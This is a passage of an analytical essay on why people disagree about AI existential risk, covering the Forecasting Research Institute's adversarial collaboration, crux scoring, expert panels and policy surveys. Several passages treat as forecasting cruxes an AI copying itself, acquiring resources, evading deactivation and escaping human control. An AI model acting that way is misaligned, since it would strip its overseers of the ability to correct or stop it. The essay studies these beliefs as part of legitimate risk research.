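The strongest evidence of peer influence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who were worried or sceptical about AI. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. This favours deference, since people who trust their peers' judgment should care what those peers conclude. It also fits absorbed belief, if they would adopt whatever view their friends held. Insincere signalling is a poorer explanation, because someone only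 displaying loyalty would have no reason to expect their private credence to follow the group's.

Participants might also have treated a change of mind among their peers as evidence of whatever caused it. If ten careful sceptics became alarmed by 2030, something alarming would probably have happened, and that would worry Tomas even if he had never met them. To separate deference from loyalty, researchers could ask whether participants would respond just as strongly to a change of mind among equally knowledgeable people in the other group.

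The study is less useful for measuring how community predicts p(doom), because the institute chose the participants for their opposing views. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants came through referrals from the philanthropic organisation that paid for the project and from the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good. The institute also noticed possible personality differences. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. If temperament leads people both to a community and to a forecast, members could agree without having influenced one another.

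The institute acknowledges that motives unrelated to evidence may have contributed to the disagreement. One commenter on its summary of the study thought this more likely for the worried side, arguing that AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. Even if this argument is correct, the worried participants were sincerely reporting a biased belief. The commenter also took the failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as a strong sign that the case for doom was weak. The worried group could reply that those records mostly concern short-term events. Each side would then be deferring to different people, perhaps reasonably.

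Deference can also keep a disagreement going after good evidence arrives. Suppose each of Tomas's colleagues would raise their estimate after a safety test if they judged the result on their own. If they all wait to see whether the others are alarmed, and take the others' calm as a sign that the result means little, nobody will change their estimate.

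## How far settling factual questions would narrow the gap

Many people expect events to settle the argument about AI. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% and someone whose p(doom) is 0.1% may each think a few more years of evidence will persuade the other. They can test this before the evidence arrives by each stating how likely a particular event is, and what their p(doom) would be if it happened and if it didn't.

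### How to score a crux

Suppose Ines and Tomas ask whether an AI system will be able to copy itself and resist shutdown by 2030. They give these answers.

| | Ines | Tomas | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 50% | 10% | |
| p(doom) if yes | 30% | 1.1% | 28.9 points |
| p(doom) if no | 10% | 0.02% | 10.0 points |
| **p(doom) now** | **20%** | **0.13%** | **19.9 points** |

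The last row follows from the others. Tomas's current figure, for example, is 10% × 1.1% + 90% × 0.02%.

A "yes" would raise both estimates, Tomas's more than eightfold. But the gap would widen from about 20 percentage points to 29, because Ines's estimate would rise by 10 points and his by only one. A "no" would lower both estimates and halve the gap, almost entirely because of the fall in Ines's.

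To work out the gap they should expect, Ines and Tomas have to weight the gap after each answer by that answer's probability, and they disagree about how likely a "yes" is. The expected gap is 19.4 points using Ines's 50%, hardly smaller than today's, and 11.9 points using Tomas's 10%. Nobody can coherently expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. If Ines thought the answer would on average leave her below 20%, she should be below 20% already. So each expects the gap to narrow only through a change in the other's average estimate. Ines expects Tomas to rise to 0.56% on average, and Tomas expects Ines to fall to 12%.

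Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define two ways of scoring a crux in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's full report on its study of worried and sceptical forecasters. A crux's value of information is how much knowing the answer is expected to change one person's belief. Its value of discrimination is how much knowing the answer is expected to change the difference between two people's beliefs. A crux is convergent if its value of discrimination is positive, meaning that the two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and divergent if the value is negative.

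Both scores use logarithms, because Rosenberg and colleagues think that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. If p is a person's current p(doom), the value of information is

P(yes) × D(p if yes, p) + P(no) × D(p if no, p)

where

D(q, p) = q log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

D is the gain a forecaster should expect from replacing the estimate p with q, if q is right and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The most valuable possible crux is an oracle that reveals whether doom will occur. By this measure, the question about self-copying AI is worth about 6% as much as an oracle to Ines and about 21% as much to Tomas.

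The value of discrimination is two people's disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer to a question. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a). When they differ on the chance of a "yes", the institute uses the geometric mean of their odds. Ines's odds are 1 to 1 and Tomas's are 1 to 9, so the mean is 1 to 3. With that 25% chance of a "yes", the expected gap between their estimates falls from 19.9 points to 14.7, and the logarithmic measure of disagreement falls by 30%.

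Ines's estimate is now about 156 times Tomas's. It would be 27 times his after a "yes" and 500 times his after a "no", so a "no" would narrow the gap in points but widen it as a ratio. The gap in points matters more when people are deciding whether a policy is worth its cost, because the number of lives a policy saves depends on how many points of risk it removes.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

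In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The institute ran one from 1 April to 31 May 2023 with 22 participants, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A version of the study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

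The institute paid participants by the hour. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators stepped in when online discussions became combative.

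| p(doom) by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but only part of that was due to argument. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Another had found that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was less disastrous for other human species than he or she had thought. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One of the four who ended lower had at one point doubled an estimate only because most other people's forecasts were higher.

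Differences over the definition of catastrophe don't explain the gap either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics thought this more likely than extinction, but their median estimate was still only 1%, compared with 32% for the worried participants.

To check whether the two groups understood each other, the Forecasting Research Institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The worried participants correctly reported that sceptics thought it would be hard to kill everyone, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that the case for it was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the other group was worried about rapid progress, commercial pressure and the difficulty of alignment. But a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the worried group's list left out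 its first argument, that survival would require many things to go right.

The earlier and larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had much the same result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%.

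Academics who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report more change in belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed such academics. About 34% said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had run studies together and could argue about the results, whereas the participants in the AI project could only agree on which results to wait for.

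### The cruxes they found

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions on which people spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. All but one of the questions would have an answer by 2030.

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one worried and one sceptical participant.

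Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair with the middle score, a sceptic and a worried participant, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Yael (worried) | Blake (sceptical) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 31.5% | 15% | |
| p(doom) if yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| p(doom) if no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |
| **p(doom) now** | **22.9%** | **0.20%** | **22.7 points** |

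As with Ines and Tomas, a "yes" would widen the gap between this pair and a "no" would narrow it. Overall they should expect the answer to remove about 5% of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point. Nearly all of the change would come from Yael, since Blake's estimate would hardly move whatever METR found. The median sceptic would respond much more strongly to a "yes", raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the event only a 1% chance.

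A single crux could in principle close far more of the gap than this. The institute gives an invented example in which one person's p(doom) is 1% and another's is 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would close 99% of the gap. No such crux turned up among the real participants, because they also disagreed about what each event would mean.

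The table shows how some of the other questions would have affected the median member of each group.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: p(doom) if yes / if no | Sceptical: p(doom) if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts who study it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 20% / 20.9% | 1% / 0.10% |
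| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Apart from whether their own peers changed their minds, the two groups wanted to know different things. The worried group wanted to know whether anyone could solve alignment. A solution would have lowered their median estimate from 25% to 2%, but made no difference to the median sceptic, who did not expect misaligned AI to kill everyone. Sceptics wanted to know whether AI would seek power in practice and whether anything could kill all of humanity. Research that answered one group's questions would therefore have done little to persuade the other.

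Some popular topics were poor cruxes for both groups, including near-term economic growth, a law requiring companies to test AI before deploying it, and whether AI could write successful apps and academic review articles. Many participants thought 4% growth would be too ordinary to indicate anything about AI, since the US economy grew that fast in the late 1990s.

The one question with a later deadline asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median worried participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and every sceptic gave it a lower chance than every worried participant. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would be good or bad news. If it happened, ten of the 22 would raise their p(doom), eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some reasoned that it would show that people could control very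 powerful AI, while others thought it would signal that dangerous AI was coming. Settling this question would be expected to widen the gap.

### How much weight the 5% can bear

The 5% figure probably understates how much the evidence up to 2030 could narrow the gap, because it measures the effect of one crux at a time. The institute did not ask what people would think if several cruxes came out the same way. A sceptic might be far more alarmed if METR found dangerous abilities, an AI swung an election, and a developer had to shut down a power-seeking system than if only one of these happened.

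A low estimate of p(doom) limits how likely a person can think it is that their estimate will rise a lot. Someone at 0.1% cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance to their estimate rising to 1%, because their expected future estimate would then exceed 0.1%. Sceptics who are sure of their view must also be sure that they won't change it much, though an unexpected event could still change it a great deal.

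People may also have different events in mind when they answer. Asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a worried person might picture a system that defies governments, and a sceptic might picture a minor incident that only technically counts. They would then give very different answers, even if they would react identically to the same incident. Rosenberg and colleagues credit this point to Alex Lawsen and think that better wording would reduce the problem without removing it.

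The participants' answers were not very stable. One question was about AI causing two disasters, the second worse than the first. The worried group's median p(doom) after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, so they went from treating the disasters as a bad sign to treating them as a mildly good one, perhaps because disasters would make people act. Their individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Many worried participants also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several of them later lowered their estimates because politicians had started paying attention.

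With only 11 people in each group, chance also affects which cruxes rank highest. The institute tested this by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same participants. The worried group's top cruxes kept their ranks fairly well, but the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was largely due to chance. The finding that no question came close to settling the dispute seems much more reliable than the 5% figure or any ranking of the questions.

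### What the rest of the disagreement is about

The two groups may disagree about what happens after 2030, which would explain why facts that people could learn by then account for so little of the gap. Both think powerful AI is very likely to arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics saying it would never happen.

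Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. A few important tasks might still need people after AI had mastered the rest, as happened with self-driving cars. An AI would need capable robots to control physical resources, and robotics might lag behind. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this possibility a 20% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 4%.

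The participants came much closer to agreement when the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were human extinction caused by AI, the loss of at least half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| At least one of these outcomes | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
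| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| **At any time in the thousand years** | **40%** | **30%** |

The figures are medians, so those for the separate periods need not add up to the total. The worried group thinks that the danger will come soon and that humanity will be fairly safe if it survives, while the sceptics think the danger will build up over centuries. The groups agree less about doom than they seem to, because a sceptic could reach 30% by expecting widespread misery and no chance of extinction. The worried group's median probability that a powerful AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was about 0.02%.

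The two groups also reason differently. A sceptic tends to ask what would have to happen for everyone to die. Someone would have to build a superhuman AI, for instance, and the AI would have to develop goals that conflicted with human survival, escape control, defeat every attempt to stop it, be capable of reaching everyone, and do all this by 2100. If each of the six steps has a one in three chance given the ones before it, p(doom) is 0.14%. A worried person tends to ask what would have to go right. If survival depends on four things, each with a 95% chance, p(doom) is about 19%. The chances given to each step are invented and none looks extreme, but the results are close to the two groups' medians. One worried participant called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure".

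Ines and Tomas could test whether this difference goes deeper than their ordinary beliefs about AI. If she accepts the 19%, she can't also accept a one in three chance for each of his six steps, so she should be able to say which steps she thinks are more likely than that. He should be able to say which of her four requirements he thinks are unnecessary, or easier to meet than she does. They'd then have a list of narrower factual disagreements. The sceptics' summary of the other side left out the argument that a worried person would start from, which suggests that the participants never fully did this.

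Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this meant. One asked whether worried people trust such arguments on most subjects or only on AI, in which case it might be special pleading. Another thought the long arguments were a side effect of the worried position, because nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened, so a sceptic can point to the historical record while anyone who expects a break with it has to explain why. A third replied that this would not make the arguments more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

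The second reader seems right about why the worried group argues as it does, and the reply seems right that this explanation does not strengthen the group's case.

A third difference is over how fast the world usually changes. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics started from the observation that societies and technologies tend to change slowly, so they found the extinction of humanity within 77 years extraordinary. The worried group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. They thought it would be extraordinary for people to live safely alongside something much more intelligent than humans.

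### Whether evidence could change these beliefs

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering some piece of evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors cannot disagree once each knows the other's final estimate and they both know that they know it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in real disputes. If Ines bases her prior on the extinction of mammoths and Tomas bases his on the slow spread of electricity, they can both be rational, hear the same arguments and still disagree.

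Still, these starting points are beliefs, and evidence can outweigh them. To raise someone from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if doom were coming as if it weren't. Several weaker pieces of evidence could together be that strong. A "yes" on the METR question would raise the median sceptic's odds about tenfold. Two independent surprises of that size would take a person from 0.12% to about 11%, and three would take them past 50%.

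Reassuring evidence would change minds much more slowly. A "no" on the same question would lower the worried group's median from 25% to 22.8%. If we treat that as one person's reaction, it would take about 26 independent results of the same strength to bring someone down from 20% to 1%. So sceptics might find out fairly quickly if AI is very dangerous, though perhaps too late to do much about it, while the worried group could reasonably go on worrying for decades even if AI is fairly safe.

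Researchers could also gather evidence about styles of reasoning by comparing past predictions that relied on long theoretical arguments with predictions based on historical trends. The institute proposes a version of this, which would test whether people who trust theoretical arguments are better or worse forecasters. The results wouldn't prove anything about AI, because AI might be an exception, but they would bear on a belief that neither group could defend very well in 2023. Of the three differences, only the one about the long-run future can't be tested now.

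### What has happened since

The tournament's early results are a small test of the belief that the world changes slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the scores AI systems later achieved on three standard tests, and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

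| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The four results all came from the same surge in AI progress, so it is fairer to count them as closer to one surprise than four. The experts considered such a surprise two or three times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

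The experts did worse on green technology. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The assumption that things change slowly would have misled a forecaster about AI but helped with climate technology. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

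The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so that accuracy gives little indication of which p(doom) is right. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

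Participants in the 2023 study did not expect even a major AI breakthrough in mathematics to change their p(doom) much. One of their cruxes asked whether by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%. The sceptics' median p(doom) would be 0.12% if AI succeeded and 0.10% if it failed. The worried group's would be slightly lower if AI succeeded, at 20% rather than 23.8%.

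Mathematical ability is also not one of the dangerous abilities in the METR question. For a "yes", an evaluator has to conclude that a leading model can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation, and a mathematical proof establishes none of these. A "no" would bring the two groups closer together, but it can't come until the deadline at the end of 2030, whereas a "yes" could come at any time before then.

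Repeated surveys can show whether people have changed their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts. In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, repeated the question.

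| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers nine months apart. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Most individuals moved only a little, with 74% staying within one point of their earlier answer, 15% going up by more than that, and 11% going down by more than that.

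On some questions about AI's abilities, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the longest tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The median superforecaster expected this length to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected it to be about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

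The evidence of the past few years has therefore brought superforecasters closer to experts about how much AI will matter and how soon, but it is much less clear whether they have moved closer about doom. The catastrophe forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth wave came too late to show how the same people's fears had changed over those nine months. A technology as important as agriculture could also be very good for people, and the superforecasters seem to expect AI to be. In the eighth wave, 70% of them thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

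## Whether policy disagreements follow from differing forecasts

Worried and sceptical forecasters might still want different laws even if they came to agree on p(doom). Stevenson thought that disagreements in attitude often come from disagreements in belief, but he admitted that nobody knew how often. To test his idea on disputes about AI, researchers have to find out what people want or value as well as what they expect. A few recent studies and public arguments contain both kinds of information.

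### Premises in podcast arguments

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, drew on nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast to study why people disagree about AI risk. The podcast is a series of long interviews whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives. They used large language models to summarise each guest's views on the subject and to break the summaries into premises and conclusions. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

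They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which produced 9,182 pairs. The models judged that the two conclusions were inconsistent in 7,526 of these. For each inconsistent pair, the models searched for premises that contradicted each other and assessed which contradictions would disappear if the speakers resolved another one. The rest counted as roots.

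| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulation by other AI systems | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
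| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence means keeping it safe for ever | About 5% | About 4% |

About 85% of the roots are causal, forecast or factual, and these are all disagreements in belief. Evaluative premises, which are claims about what is good or bad, are the closest to Stevenson's attitudes. They make up a smaller share of the roots than of the premises, so speakers mention values more often than they disagree over them.

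Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who are near opposite ends of the range of opinion on p(doom), illustrate the pattern. LeCun told Fridman that people's own AI assistants would filter out manipulative AI much as spam filters catch junk mail, and that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, with no second chance after a disaster. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to an unrecoverable disaster.

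Koçak and colleagues compared pessimists and optimists speaking on the same topic and found that the two sides used a similar mix of premises. They found no sign that pessimists argue from their values and optimists from their forecasts, as some people suspect.

In arguments about AI companions, by contrast, differences over values made up 33.4% of the contradictions, compared with 25.6% of the premises. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, argued that conversational AI could reduce loneliness on a large scale. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits but considered real human company preferable, so more measurements of loneliness would not settle that argument.

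The result for companions suggests that the method can detect conflicts over values, which makes the low figure for existential risk more believable. However, the companion result came from only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the difference between 33.4% and 25.6% was not statistically significant.

### Values that speakers leave out

The main weakness of this evidence is that people often don't state their values. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises by working out what a speaker must have assumed for the argument to make sense. This should work well for values that nearly everyone shares, such as the view that extinction is bad. It is much less likely to reveal how large a risk of extinction a speaker would accept for a cure for cancer, because an argument that AI is dangerous makes sense whatever level of risk the speaker would accept.

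Koçak and colleagues reply that the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave people two months to bring up unstated values, and that their differences were still about forecasts and causal beliefs. But the participants were trying to explain a gap between two probabilities, so they had little reason to discuss how much risk was worth taking.

The podcast study has a similar limitation. Most of its conclusions about existential risk concern how dangerous AI is, which is a question of belief, whereas Stevenson's claim was about people who want different things. It would be surprising if people who disagreed about whether anyone can control a superintelligence disagreed mainly about values.

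One of the study's examples about jobs comes closer to testing whether policy disagreements follow from differing forecasts. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Altman told Fridman that the transition would make society richer and was no cause for concern, while Dalio wanted governments to treat it as an emergency. The models identified four roots of the disagreement. Two were causal: whether the gains would spread widely, and whether displaced workers would recover without help. The other two were evaluative: whether the transition was desirable despite the harm to social stability, and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to help the losers. Values mattered more once the speakers disagreed about what to do. But this is a single pair, and across all the arguments about jobs, values accounted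 for only 6.7% of the roots.

Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that podcast guests may also give reasons other than the ones that persuaded them. An executive who would accept a 10% chance of extinction in order to build AI first is unlikely to admit this on a podcast, where it is far easier to say that the risk is small. If many guests did this, a conflict over values would look like a conflict over forecasts in the transcripts.

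The evidence is also less extensive than the number of pairs may suggest, because all 7,526 come from combining 193 conclusions by guests on one programme that tends to cover technical subjects. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 arguments that the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. They were checking whether the models had summarised people's reasoning properly, which is easier to judge than whether resolving one disagreement would resolve another.

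### What experts believe and how fast they want AI

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. He also asked them when people should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible.

Many of the answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views. Experts with the first view thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those with the second view expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. People with the first view tended to want AGI sooner. Those who would build AGI soon gave the statement that people can always turn AI off an average rating of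 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build it.

We would expect this pattern if preferences about AI depend on beliefs about it. An expert who is confident that the off switch will work has much less reason to delay. But the same pattern would appear if experts eager for AGI persuaded themselves that the off switch will work. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured everyone's beliefs and preferences at the same time.

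Of the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, because an expert can think the public's fear of AI is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on the danger.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments rather than from rejecting them. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off, and 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Only 15% of those who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41%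 of the rest.

If Field is right, part of the policy dispute exists because one side has not yet heard the other's case, and explaining it should help. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field also gave each expert one of four short passages, chosen at random, including an emotional account of the near future and an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. None clearly changed people's views. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

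About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and some may have done so because they already cared about the subject. Only around ten respondents were safety researchers, so the figures for that group could easily be misleading.

### Agreement despite different forecasts

People can also want the same policy without agreeing on the odds. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 audience members answered the same questions before and after the talk. Afterwards, 96% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

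Their probability estimates varied much more. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges that ran from under 5% to above 95%. After the talk, 65% put the chance at 40% or higher and 35% put it lower. At least three in ten therefore supported making AI a global priority while giving a probability below 40%.

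The respondents were unusual in that they had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title, and only about half of the audience of 180 completed both surveys. Soares also co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him even though the answers were anonymous. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

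The wording is a bigger problem than the audience. The statement doesn't propose a law, name anyone who should act, or mention a trade-off. When it first appeared in 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and went on building more powerful AI. Ines and Tomas could both sign it, and then Ines could campaign for a pause while Tomas went back to work at an AI company. Their agreement would be very weak evidence of how either would vote on a treaty.

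During the evening, the average probability rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed with the statement rose from 73% to 85%. People may have wanted more action because they came to think the risk was higher, but a persuasive speaker could also have changed both answers separately.

Two groups of writers with very different expectations provide a more demanding example. "AI 2027", which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project co-wrote, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. "AI as Normal Technology", by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In late 2025, Lifland, Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with two of Lifland's co-authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

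Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet all five wanted independent audits of advanced AI, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and a rule against letting today's AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI very rapidly in secret, and that governments should watch for this.

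The policies they chose are about the next few years, and their forecasts for those years were close, so the policies may still have followed from the forecasts. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop at which some of its authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Both groups thought that the most advanced kind of AI would probably not arrive before 2029.

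Most of these measures also cost little. An audit is worth having if it has even a small chance of uncovering something dangerous, so people with very different estimates can support it. The list does not include a pause in AI development, which Lifland favours and which would cost far more.

Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that their framework would have failed if the kind of AI Lifland expects arrived within a decade. They therefore disagree with Lifland at least partly about whether it will arrive that soon, and they would need different policies if it did.

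All the authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. If AI is advancing faster than both groups expected, they may soon have to discuss the expensive policies they left out.

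### When support does not track predicted effects

People who agree about what a policy would do to the economy may still disagree about whether to adopt it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and several other groups about six policies for dealing with AI's economic impact. For four of these policies, the table gives the economists' median predictions for 2030, in percentage points, and the support among economists and the public. The labour force includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one.

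| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on share of adults in the labour force | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
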